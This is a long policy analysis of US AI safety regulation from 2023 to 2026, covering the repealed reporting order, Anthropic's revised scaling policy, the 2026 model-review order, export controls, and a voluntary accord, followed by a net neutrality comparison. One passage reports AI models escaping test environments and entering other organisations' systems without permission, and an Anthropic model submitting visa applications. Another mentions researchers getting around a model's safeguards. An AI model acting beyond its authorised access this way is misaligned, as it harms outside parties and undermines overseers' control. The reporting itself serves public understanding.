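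Order 14148 revoked 78 orders and memoranda. The complaints in its opening section are about diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and it gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order. The White House gave one in July 2025, when its *2025 AI Action Plan* said that Biden's AI order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". So the administration objected at least as much to the rules that might have followed as to the reports themselves. It had some grounds for expecting such rules, because Biden had also used the order to tell the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating AI models that might help people make weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations.

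The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. A later president could give the same instruction as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force.

It did not end the companies' commitments either. Under the September 2023 text, companies intend their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect, with no exception for a change of president. The text does not specify whether state laws count. If they do, a company could argue that its commitments lapsed when California and New York began to regulate frontier developers, even though those laws may not cover everything in the original list.

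The government kept its testing centre but changed its name and priorities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to impose standards.

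CAISI stayed within NIST, and the U.S. Department of Commerce still wanted it to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including whether they contained backdoors, and oppose foreign rules that it considered burdensome to American technology. The announcement did not mention bias or discrimination, which the 2023 promises had covered.

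The department has since renamed the centre again, to CAISSI. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a November note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expected the new Congress to ask what evaluations the centre now runs and how recent leadership and staff changes have affected its capacity and independence.

### Testing and disclosure after January 2025

Before Trump took office, experts told FedScoop they expected the new administration to put less pressure on companies over discrimination and transparency. FedScoop still thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas their promises covered. The larger developers' actions over the following year broadly fit that forecast, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

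More developers published safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, well before the repeal. By March 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic, including those two, had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The total does not show when the other nine adopted theirs, so it cannot establish whether adoption sped up or slowed down after January 2025.

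It also gives little information about how much testing companies do. Rost cites a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that the policies varied substantially and shared no common threshold for a dangerous capability. Rost rates frontier developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on four of six criteria. One of the four is accountability, because no outside body can make a company justify a decision or face consequences for it. These are one researcher's ratings from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the repeal made matters worse. Rost also notes that the companies have invested more in safety than any law required.

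At least one developer strengthened its safeguards after the repeal. In May 2025, four months after Trump revoked the order, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for some of its models, mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, which are programs that check what users type and what the model answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) describes the costs of the protections as reasonable and says its own policy pushed it to develop them.

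Anthropic also had a testing problem that the change of president did not cause. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A developer in this position might spend more on testing and still be less able to say whether a model is safe.

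### Anthropic's weaker promise

The clearest change in a developer's commitments came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, with version 3.0. Earlier versions set levels of dangerous capability and described the safeguards a model would need at each. They also implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place, a commitment that version 3.0 dropped.

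Anthropic named three things that had made its old policy hard to sustain: "an anti-regulatory political climate", the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger level, and the need for safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone. Its example of such a safeguard was security strong enough to keep the most capable government hackers from stealing a model. The research organisation RAND has judged this impossible at present and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies.

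Anthropic did not mention the revocation of Biden's order in its announcement. It complained that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It had hoped that by the time models became much more capable, it could work with governments on safeguards that one company would struggle to provide alone. It now described getting governments to engage with AI safety as a long-term project. This supports the view that federal policy affects what companies are willing to promise, but it is much weaker evidence that they cut their testing because a reporting duty had disappeared. A company weakening a public promise also has reason to attribute the change to things outside its control.

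Williams and Freund explain that several of the changes affect what Anthropic has to test for or demonstrate. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 sets a much higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and no longer commits the company to making such a case. It also removes radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, and it makes protection against theft by foreign governments a recommendation for the whole industry rather than something Anthropic promises to do by itself.

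On the other hand, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund were at first critical of the new policy but came to view it more favourably, partly because they found no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their main remaining concern is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review only in narrow circumstances.

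The promise to pause had never been credible, because Anthropic could change or escape it with few legal consequences. It was also an example of what Kydland and Prescott called time inconsistency, since a pause is easy to promise years in advance but much harder to carry out once competitors are about to release similar models. Williams and Freund write that they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a danger level, since doing so could have triggered costly safeguards or a halt.

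The revision still damaged trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI developer's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering more transparency in return.

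Later promises have also been easy to revise. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 20 months to May 2025 and another five between February and July 2026, although most of the recent changes appear minor from their version numbers. WilmerHale now advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that any they make match what they tell Congress and regulators. If developers follow that advice, a future administration that relies on promises may get fewer of them, because of legal exposure and not necessarily because developers fear another policy reversal.

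### Whether the repeal caused the changes

Under the option-value argument, this repeal should have had only a small direct effect. Developers had invested little in complying with the federal regime, because the reporting took so few hours and they had separately promised to do the testing. Much of that testing was useful to them even without a mandate. Ending the reports therefore saved them almost nothing.

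The repeal may have mattered more by changing what developers expected. While Biden's order was in force, they could reasonably expect reporting to lead to standards and perhaps later to a legal duty to test. That expectation gave companies a reason to hire evaluators early, and the revocation weakened it. The administration's own remark about a foreshadowed regime is a reason to look for this effect, but it is hard to observe because companies seldom announce hiring they decided against.

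Some of the weakening began before the 2024 election, while Biden's order was still in force. Rost notes that OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI, in mid-2024, and that senior safety researchers left. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the escape clause in its own policy. The original clause allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. Under the new version, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a danger level without equivalent protections.

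Britain is another reason for caution, because its government made a similar shift in priorities to the American one without repealing a comparable order. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to Rost, removed bias and discrimination from its remit. Both governments may have been responding to the same change in the politics of AI, although Britain may also have been following the American lead.

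Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But competition depends partly on federal policy, because a cautious company would lose less ground to its rivals if the law held every developer to the same safeguards. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Biden's order would not have solved this problem, because nothing in it could have slowed a competitor. By the two heads' account, a binding rule for every developer would have helped, but the United States had not had one under either president.

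Meanwhile, California, New York and the European Union began to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new Risk Reports contain broadly the information that California and the EU already expect from developers. Some of the increase in transparency after the federal repeal may therefore be compliance with other governments' rules. This would fit Fabrizio's finding that a state's past repeal weakened only the response to that state's own mandate.

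Comparing different kinds of tests could help separate these causes. The 2023 promises covered both weapons-related dangers and social harms such as bias, but CAISI's new mission covers only the weapons-related dangers. If federal priorities drove companies' decisions, testing for bias should have fallen more after January 2025 than testing for help with biological weapons. Competitive pressure would give companies a reason to cut both. The comparison would be imperfect because the British institute dropped bias from its remit at about the same time, and biological risks became more pressing as models improved.

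Differences between companies would also help separate the effect of the repeal from that of competition. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with the government in 2024, while several other companies had made only the public promises. Some developers sell widely in Europe and must meet its rules regardless of US federal policy, while others depend more on the American market. If testing fell mainly at companies with little exposure to European or state law, that would suggest the federal repeal was the cause. If all developers cut back whenever a rival was about to launch a model, competition would be the better explanation.

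Either comparison needs records for individual models from 2023 onwards. The most useful would be the number of days testers had before release, the delay before the company published its safety report, and the staff and computing power it assigned to testing. Scores in transparency indexes would be less informative, because a company can disclose more to satisfy a new law while testing less. The records also need dates, because cuts to testing made before November 2024 cannot be a response to the repeal, and cuts made between the election and the inauguration could reflect companies' expectation of it.

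The Commerce Department already holds part of the baseline. In January 2024, while the reporting duty was in force, it surveyed developers about their models and safety tests, and the proposed rule would have required quarterly updates. The Defense Production Act keeps the survey answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

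## The return of federal model review in 2026 under the same president

Less than 17 months after revoking Biden's AI order, and with no election in between, President Trump signed his own order setting up government examination of frontier models before release. Participation was officially voluntary throughout, but in the weeks after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using one developer's best models, which took them off the market, and the government asked a second developer to hold back a launch.

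### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), it was the first model to cause panic, and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. But even a deregulating government finds the danger of hacking hard to ignore, because its own computers are among the targets.

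On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies would share early versions of their models, and CAISI would lead the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements under Biden in 2024.

The White House was meanwhile considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting every new model. One option was a formal review, but some officials wanted the government to see models first without having the power to block them. Sources at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

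Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. He withdrew it after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the ceremony, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block. Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders. The version he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days for review instead of 90.

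That version is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process in which the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so they can repair their own systems.

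Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the model goes to the trusted partners, though many summaries describe them as a review period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order covers only hacking and does not provide for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might escape its developer's control. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that broader AI safety was not the order's main focus. The order puts the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in charge and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI had been doing this kind of work.

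PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the order "a full circle", but the new review is voluntary. Biden's order required developers to report on their tests, whereas Trump's requests access to the models themselves. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

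### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, the government restricted two models under a different law. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export directive from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

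The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can privately notify a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such notices to chip makers about particular customers in China. Before this directive, the department was not known to have applied the power to every foreigner, or to AI models that were not already under export controls.

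The letter that ended the controls on 30 June fits this reading. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. This included "deemed" exports, which in law means releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country.

In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The government had already let some trusted cyber-defence partners use Mythos 5 again. Other customers got access back on 1 July.

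The government treated OpenAI less harshly while the controls were in force. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

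### The security reasons and the criticism

The administration could cite a real danger. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with safeguards that kept ordinary users from accessing the model's hacking abilities. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around those safeguards. Anonymous sources suggested that officials feared a group linked to China would use the method, although The Next Web treats that motive as unconfirmed. If a model can find holes in bank and hospital software faster than staff can fix them, a few weeks' head start helps the defenders. Normal rulemaking would have been far too slow for the emergency.

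Anthropic had also argued publicly that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. It believed that the method unlocked Mythos's abilities in only one specific instance, and that it would get similar help from other public models, including GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. If that was right, withdrawing Fable did little to protect anyone. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders could not judge which side was right. Lutnick's department lifted the controls after 18 days, which could mean that Anthropic had fixed the problem or that officials had overreacted at first. Several news outlets thought it more likely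 that the administration had given way to industry criticism and worries about foreign competitors.

Some people in the industry suspected that the June directive came from a grudge against Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about models with powerful hacking abilities in general, though it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

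The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the lack of limits. Without public criteria or a right of appeal, it argues, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested. It gives no evidence that this has happened. Just Security makes the more modest criticism that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives as tools, which leave other developers guessing what would trigger the next one.

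### How a voluntary scheme became close to compulsory

On the day Trump signed the order, WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* told clients that the order gave the government no veto and left developers in control of their release dates. That was right about the text, but the clause about licensing covers only what its own section authorises, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The government imposed the export controls under one of those powers. The Center for American Progress calls the controls a "stark contradiction" of the order, which is a fair description of the policy, though the two are legally compatible.

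After 12 June, a developer that declined to take part would be launching its model under a government that had shown it could remove one within hours. The two episodes give a rough idea of the incentive to take part. OpenAI waited 12 days between its restricted launch and the reported approval, while Anthropic's customers lost access for about 19. Suppose a developer can either ask first and lose 12 days of sales, or launch at once and risk losing 19. If each day's sales are worth the same, asking first loses less on average only when the chance of being cut off is above 63%.

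Losing a product that customers already rely on probably costs more per day than launching it late. If it costs twice as much, the threshold falls to 32%, and if it costs four times as much, the threshold falls to 16%. A recall of unknown length would also frighten a company that wants to sell shares. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a public listing that same month, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Most developers would ask the government before releasing a model, even if it rarely threatened them and did so only in private.

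Developers have other reasons to take part. WilmerHale expected the voluntary terms to appear in government purchasing standards and contracts. Cooper and colleagues noted that a developer that skipped the tests could face criticism if its model later caused harm. A developer is also unlikely to launch a model without the government noticing, since the government follows the leading companies closely and already had testing agreements with five of them.

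Secrecy adds to the pressure. Agencies reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August, but the administration did not publish it, and the benchmarks that decide which models it covers are classified. A developer that cannot look up the rules has to ask officials what they want, and its competitors cannot check whether they are getting the same treatment. In September, a coalition asked the White House to release the framework so that Congress could draw on it for legislation (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

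No law requires developers to submit their models, so none of this is mandatory review in the strict sense. However, the government has delayed one launch and interrupted another product, which is most of what a formal reviewer could do. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of licensing, though its evidence comes mainly from two companies over a few weeks. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly observed in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

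### Why the reversal needed no election

Officials could create or withdraw every measure the administration used in these months by signing a document. The administration withdrew the draft order on the day set for its signing ceremony and ended the export controls with a letter. In June 2025 Lutnick had announced that standards would no longer limit innovators, and a year later his department stopped a commercial product. A change of party raises the risk to orders and agencies, but these reversals happened under the same party. They came from a jump in what AI models could do, combined with a dispute among the president's advisers that Cooper and colleagues described in June as unresolved.

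A policy reversal under the same president affects safety testing differently from an election. A developer can benefit from waiting for an election because the result comes on a known date. If policy can change in any week, the developer learns much less by waiting until a particular date, so it has less reason to postpone spending.

Policy can also shift towards more oversight, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when a demand arrived on a Friday evening and took effect immediately. A developer with a trained team and recent test results can answer such a demand faster than one starting from nothing. Frequent changes in both directions may therefore encourage companies to keep some testing capacity, at least for hacking, where the government has intervened. The secret benchmarks weaken this incentive because a developer does not know which results would satisfy the NSA.

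Reversals may still make investors more cautious. Within hours of the event, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the directive would make investors doubt whether American AI companies were safe investments. Nobody has measured such an effect.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", his new name for it. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to share its models with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

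The accord describes four layers of checks for companies that train and release frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
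- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them

The list is broader than the June order, which dealt only with hacking. It focuses on who checks the work, whereas the 2023 promises focused on which tests to run. Companies also agreed to prevent their models from accidentally breaking into outside systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments, including four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

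The accord created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its three vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Before the task force had formally met, its leaders took its first action, warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". They were responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

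The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other failures. He publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives earlier in the year, which may make the company reluctant to share information with him.

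On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

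The dates make the promises easier to enforce indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deception, and its chairman helps to lead the task force. "We will hire an auditor by 31 December" is much easier to prove false than the 2023 promises to test models before release. But a later chairman might take no interest, and then only concern for their reputations would push companies to keep the commitments.

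### What companies spent and what they promised

Anthropic responded to the export controls by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the controls ended, it called for a consistent way to assess and fix methods of bypassing safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had just lost its main product for 19 days, so it had an obvious interest in rules that would prevent a repeat, but a statutory process would also bind it in ways that the June directive did not.

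Companies were more careful in their direct dealings with the White House. Anthropic publicly called the directive a "misunderstanding" and spent much of June meeting officials in Washington, although it was already challenging the Pentagon's separate "supply chain risk" label in court. OpenAI complained about its restricted launch but complied. Before the June order, however, industry leaders had lobbied hard and apparently won a shorter review. They seem to have found it safer to argue over a draft order than to resist a request about a finished model, when each day of argument means lost sales.

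In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

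Both announcements followed the accord and fit its call for outside evaluators. Anthropic's came only 16 days later, which is very quick for an arrangement involving sensitive access, so the company had probably begun planning it earlier. Incidents with its own models, pressure from customers and the prospect of legislation could all have contributed. It is uncertain whether the embedded groups will count as the external auditors due by 31 December, because evaluators study whether a model is dangerous, while auditors check whether a company's controls operate as described.

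| Response | New testing work | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for CAISI | Yes, mostly by government staff | Staff time and possible delay |
| Restricted launch of GPT-5.6 | Not necessarily | About 12 days of wider sales |
| Anthropic's June undertakings | Some, if it goes beyond existing monitoring | Staff and software |
| Embedded outside assessors | Yes | Staff time, computing power and the risk of critical reports |
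| The December deadlines | None until the auditors and teams start | Little so far |

Companies that already had safety teams and published frameworks, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, will probably have to change least to meet the deadlines, because they could give an existing team the new title. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so a team that monitors model safety might be a larger addition there. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for a small amount of work, and nothing obliges it to publish the contract or the auditor's findings. Of the five commitments, companies have to announce only the timetable for technical controls, so outsiders may struggle to check whether the companies have kept the other four.

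## Net neutrality: a rule reversed repeatedly and a disputed effect on investment

Net neutrality rules require broadband providers to treat all lawful internet traffic alike. Under the main US version, a provider may not block or slow particular websites, or charge them for faster delivery.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, has adopted net neutrality rules three times since 2010. It repealed one version, and courts struck down the other two. Internet providers warned that the rules would make them invest less, and economists have tried to measure whether they did. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI safety testing.

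### How the rules came and went

The legal dispute is over whether broadband is a "telecommunications service" or an "information service" under US communications law. A telecommunications service carries data unchanged between points the user chooses. Its provider is a common carrier, like a railway, and the FCC can regulate it closely, including its prices. An information service lets people obtain, store or process information, and the FCC has much less power over it. The FCC treated internet access as an information service for almost 20 years, as the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). In 2010 the FCC tried to impose net neutrality without changing the category, but in 2014 another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that it could impose such rules only on common carriers.

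In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. Its three Democratic commissioners voted for the change and its two Republicans voted against it. Republicans gained a majority after Donald Trump became president, and in December 2017 they voted to reverse the classification and remove the bans. Their order, *Restoring Internet Freedom*, still required providers to disclose how they managed traffic. In 2024, under President Biden, the FCC restored the 2015 approach.

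The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 order and its repeal under the *Chevron* doctrine, although Congress had not changed the relevant definitions between the two. The FCC could therefore reverse its position whenever its majority changed.

The Sixth Circuit suspended the 2024 order that August and struck it down on 2 January 2025. *Loper Bright* had ended *Chevron* deference by then, so the judges decided for themselves that broadband is an information service, and wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". The FCC could have tried again with better reasons if the court had only found the order badly explained. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the agency will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts.

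The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and in August public interest groups decided not to take it to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re*. Another appeals court could still disagree if a future FCC adopted a new order, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the era of reversals is probably over (*6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order*, 2025). Federal policy became more stable because the FCC lost the power to change it. A model review rule based on an old or general statute could end the same way.

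### California's law and the broadband money

The ruling concerned the FCC's powers, so state net neutrality laws stayed in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes. California's laws are the strongest in the country, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026). A national provider therefore still has similar duties in the most populous state.

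The Trump administration has tried to stop states from enforcing net neutrality laws by attaching conditions to federal money. Congress created a broadband construction programme in 2021, and under terms the administration revised in late 2025, states that take the money must stop enforcing these laws. For California, the ban would last 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). The terms also cover state rules that affect broadband prices. Public Knowledge, a group that supports net neutrality, estimates that accepting the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040.

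In November 2026, California accepted $1.4 billion to connect 270,000 people but told the federal government that it did not believe it had to stop enforcing its laws in return. Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick had argued in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (2026) that the state should challenge that condition in court before taking the money. A state law can thus outlast a federal repeal, but the state may have to defend it for years.

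### Competing tallies of capital spending

The simplest evidence is providers' total spending. The trade association USTelecom publishes the best-known totals, which Hooton reports in *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate*.

| Year | Broadband providers' capital spending | Federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $78.0 billion | A court struck down the 2010 rules in January |
| 2015 | $77.5 billion | New rules from the spring |
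| 2016 | $74.8 billion | Rules in force |
| 2017 | $76.3 billion | Rules in force, with a vote to repeal them in December |

Spending fell by about 4% between 2014 and 2016. The FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2017), a fact sheet issued before the repeal vote, emphasised that investment had fallen for two years in a row, a first for the internet era outside a recession. But spending rose by 2% in 2017, before the repeal took effect. USTelecom did not claim to have shown what caused the changes.

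Free Press, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, calculated that spending by publicly traded providers was 5.3% higher in the two years after the 2015 decision than in the two years before. This could be true even if spending fell in both of the later years. Suppose an industry spends 70, 78, 77 and 75 over four years, with a new rule after the second. Spending falls in both years under the rule, but the total for those years is still 2.7% higher than for the first two because the first year was low. Opponents of the rule would use the second year alone as the baseline, while supporters would use both earlier years.

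The two sides also disagree about which spending to include. The economist Hal Singer found that investment by a small group of companies fell after 2015, but AT&T accounted for 93% of the decline, and only after Singer had excluded some of AT&T's spending. In a filing, Free Press (2024) called the industry side's tallies misleading and inaccurate.

The FCC's reading of the evidence changed with its leadership. In 2017 an unsigned FCC paper rejected the claim that the rules had reduced investment, but by the end of the year the agency had adopted that claim as a reason for repeal. In 2024 it argued in a draft order that restoring the rules would increase investment, according to the Phoenix Center, a think tank that opposes utility-style regulation. The FCC reasoned that an open internet encourages new online services, which increase demand for faster networks.

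### Estimates of what would have happened without the rules

George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, compared telecoms with other industries to estimate what providers would have invested without the rules, which a before-and-after tally cannot show. According to the Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*, he found that actual investment from 2011 to 2015 differed from that estimate by 20 to 30%, or $30 to $40 billion a year. By his broad measure, actual investment averaged $126 billion a year, far more than USTelecom counts.

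Broadband was still an information service for most of that period, so Ford's estimate mainly measures the effect of the threat of reclassification, which entered the debate in 2010. If the estimate is right, the threat greatly reduced investment years before the rule existed. But Hooton objects that Ford used too few controls and did not account for effects on the comparison industries. The estimated loss is also about ten times the fall in USTelecom's investment totals after the FCC reclassified broadband.

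Hooton's own study, published in 2019, compared telecoms companies with companies in all other industries, using quarterly filings from 2009 to September 2018. It found no statistically significant effect on investment from either the 2010 or the 2015 rules. For 2015, the estimate was a fall of $4.4 million per company per quarter, with a standard error of $47.9 million. That gives a 95% range from a fall of about $98 million to a rise of about $90 million. Telecoms companies invested an average of only $61 million per quarter, so the study cannot exclude a large effect in either direction, and Hooton's conclusion that the rules had "no impact" is too strong.

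The choice of data is another weakness. Companies often plan capital spending years ahead, so Hooton tried to capture new decisions by using an accounting item for capital costs incurred but not yet paid. That figure can depend on when bills fall due as well as on how much a company is building. Brogan (2019), writing for USTelecom in *Study Fails to Show Utility Regulation Does Not Affect Broadband Investment*, argues that the data do not measure capital investment at all. Both Brogan and Hooton have connections to the dispute. Hooton was chief economist of the Internet Association, which represented online companies and supported net neutrality, though he says he did this study independently.

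In *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks*, Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2022) measured investment by counting new fibre-based connections rather than using company accounts. Their data cover 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 2000 to 2021. They compared changes in countries that adopted net neutrality rules with changes in countries that had not yet done so, allowing for factors such as interest rates and competition. They estimate that new fibre investment falls by about 22 to 25% the year after a country adopts rules.

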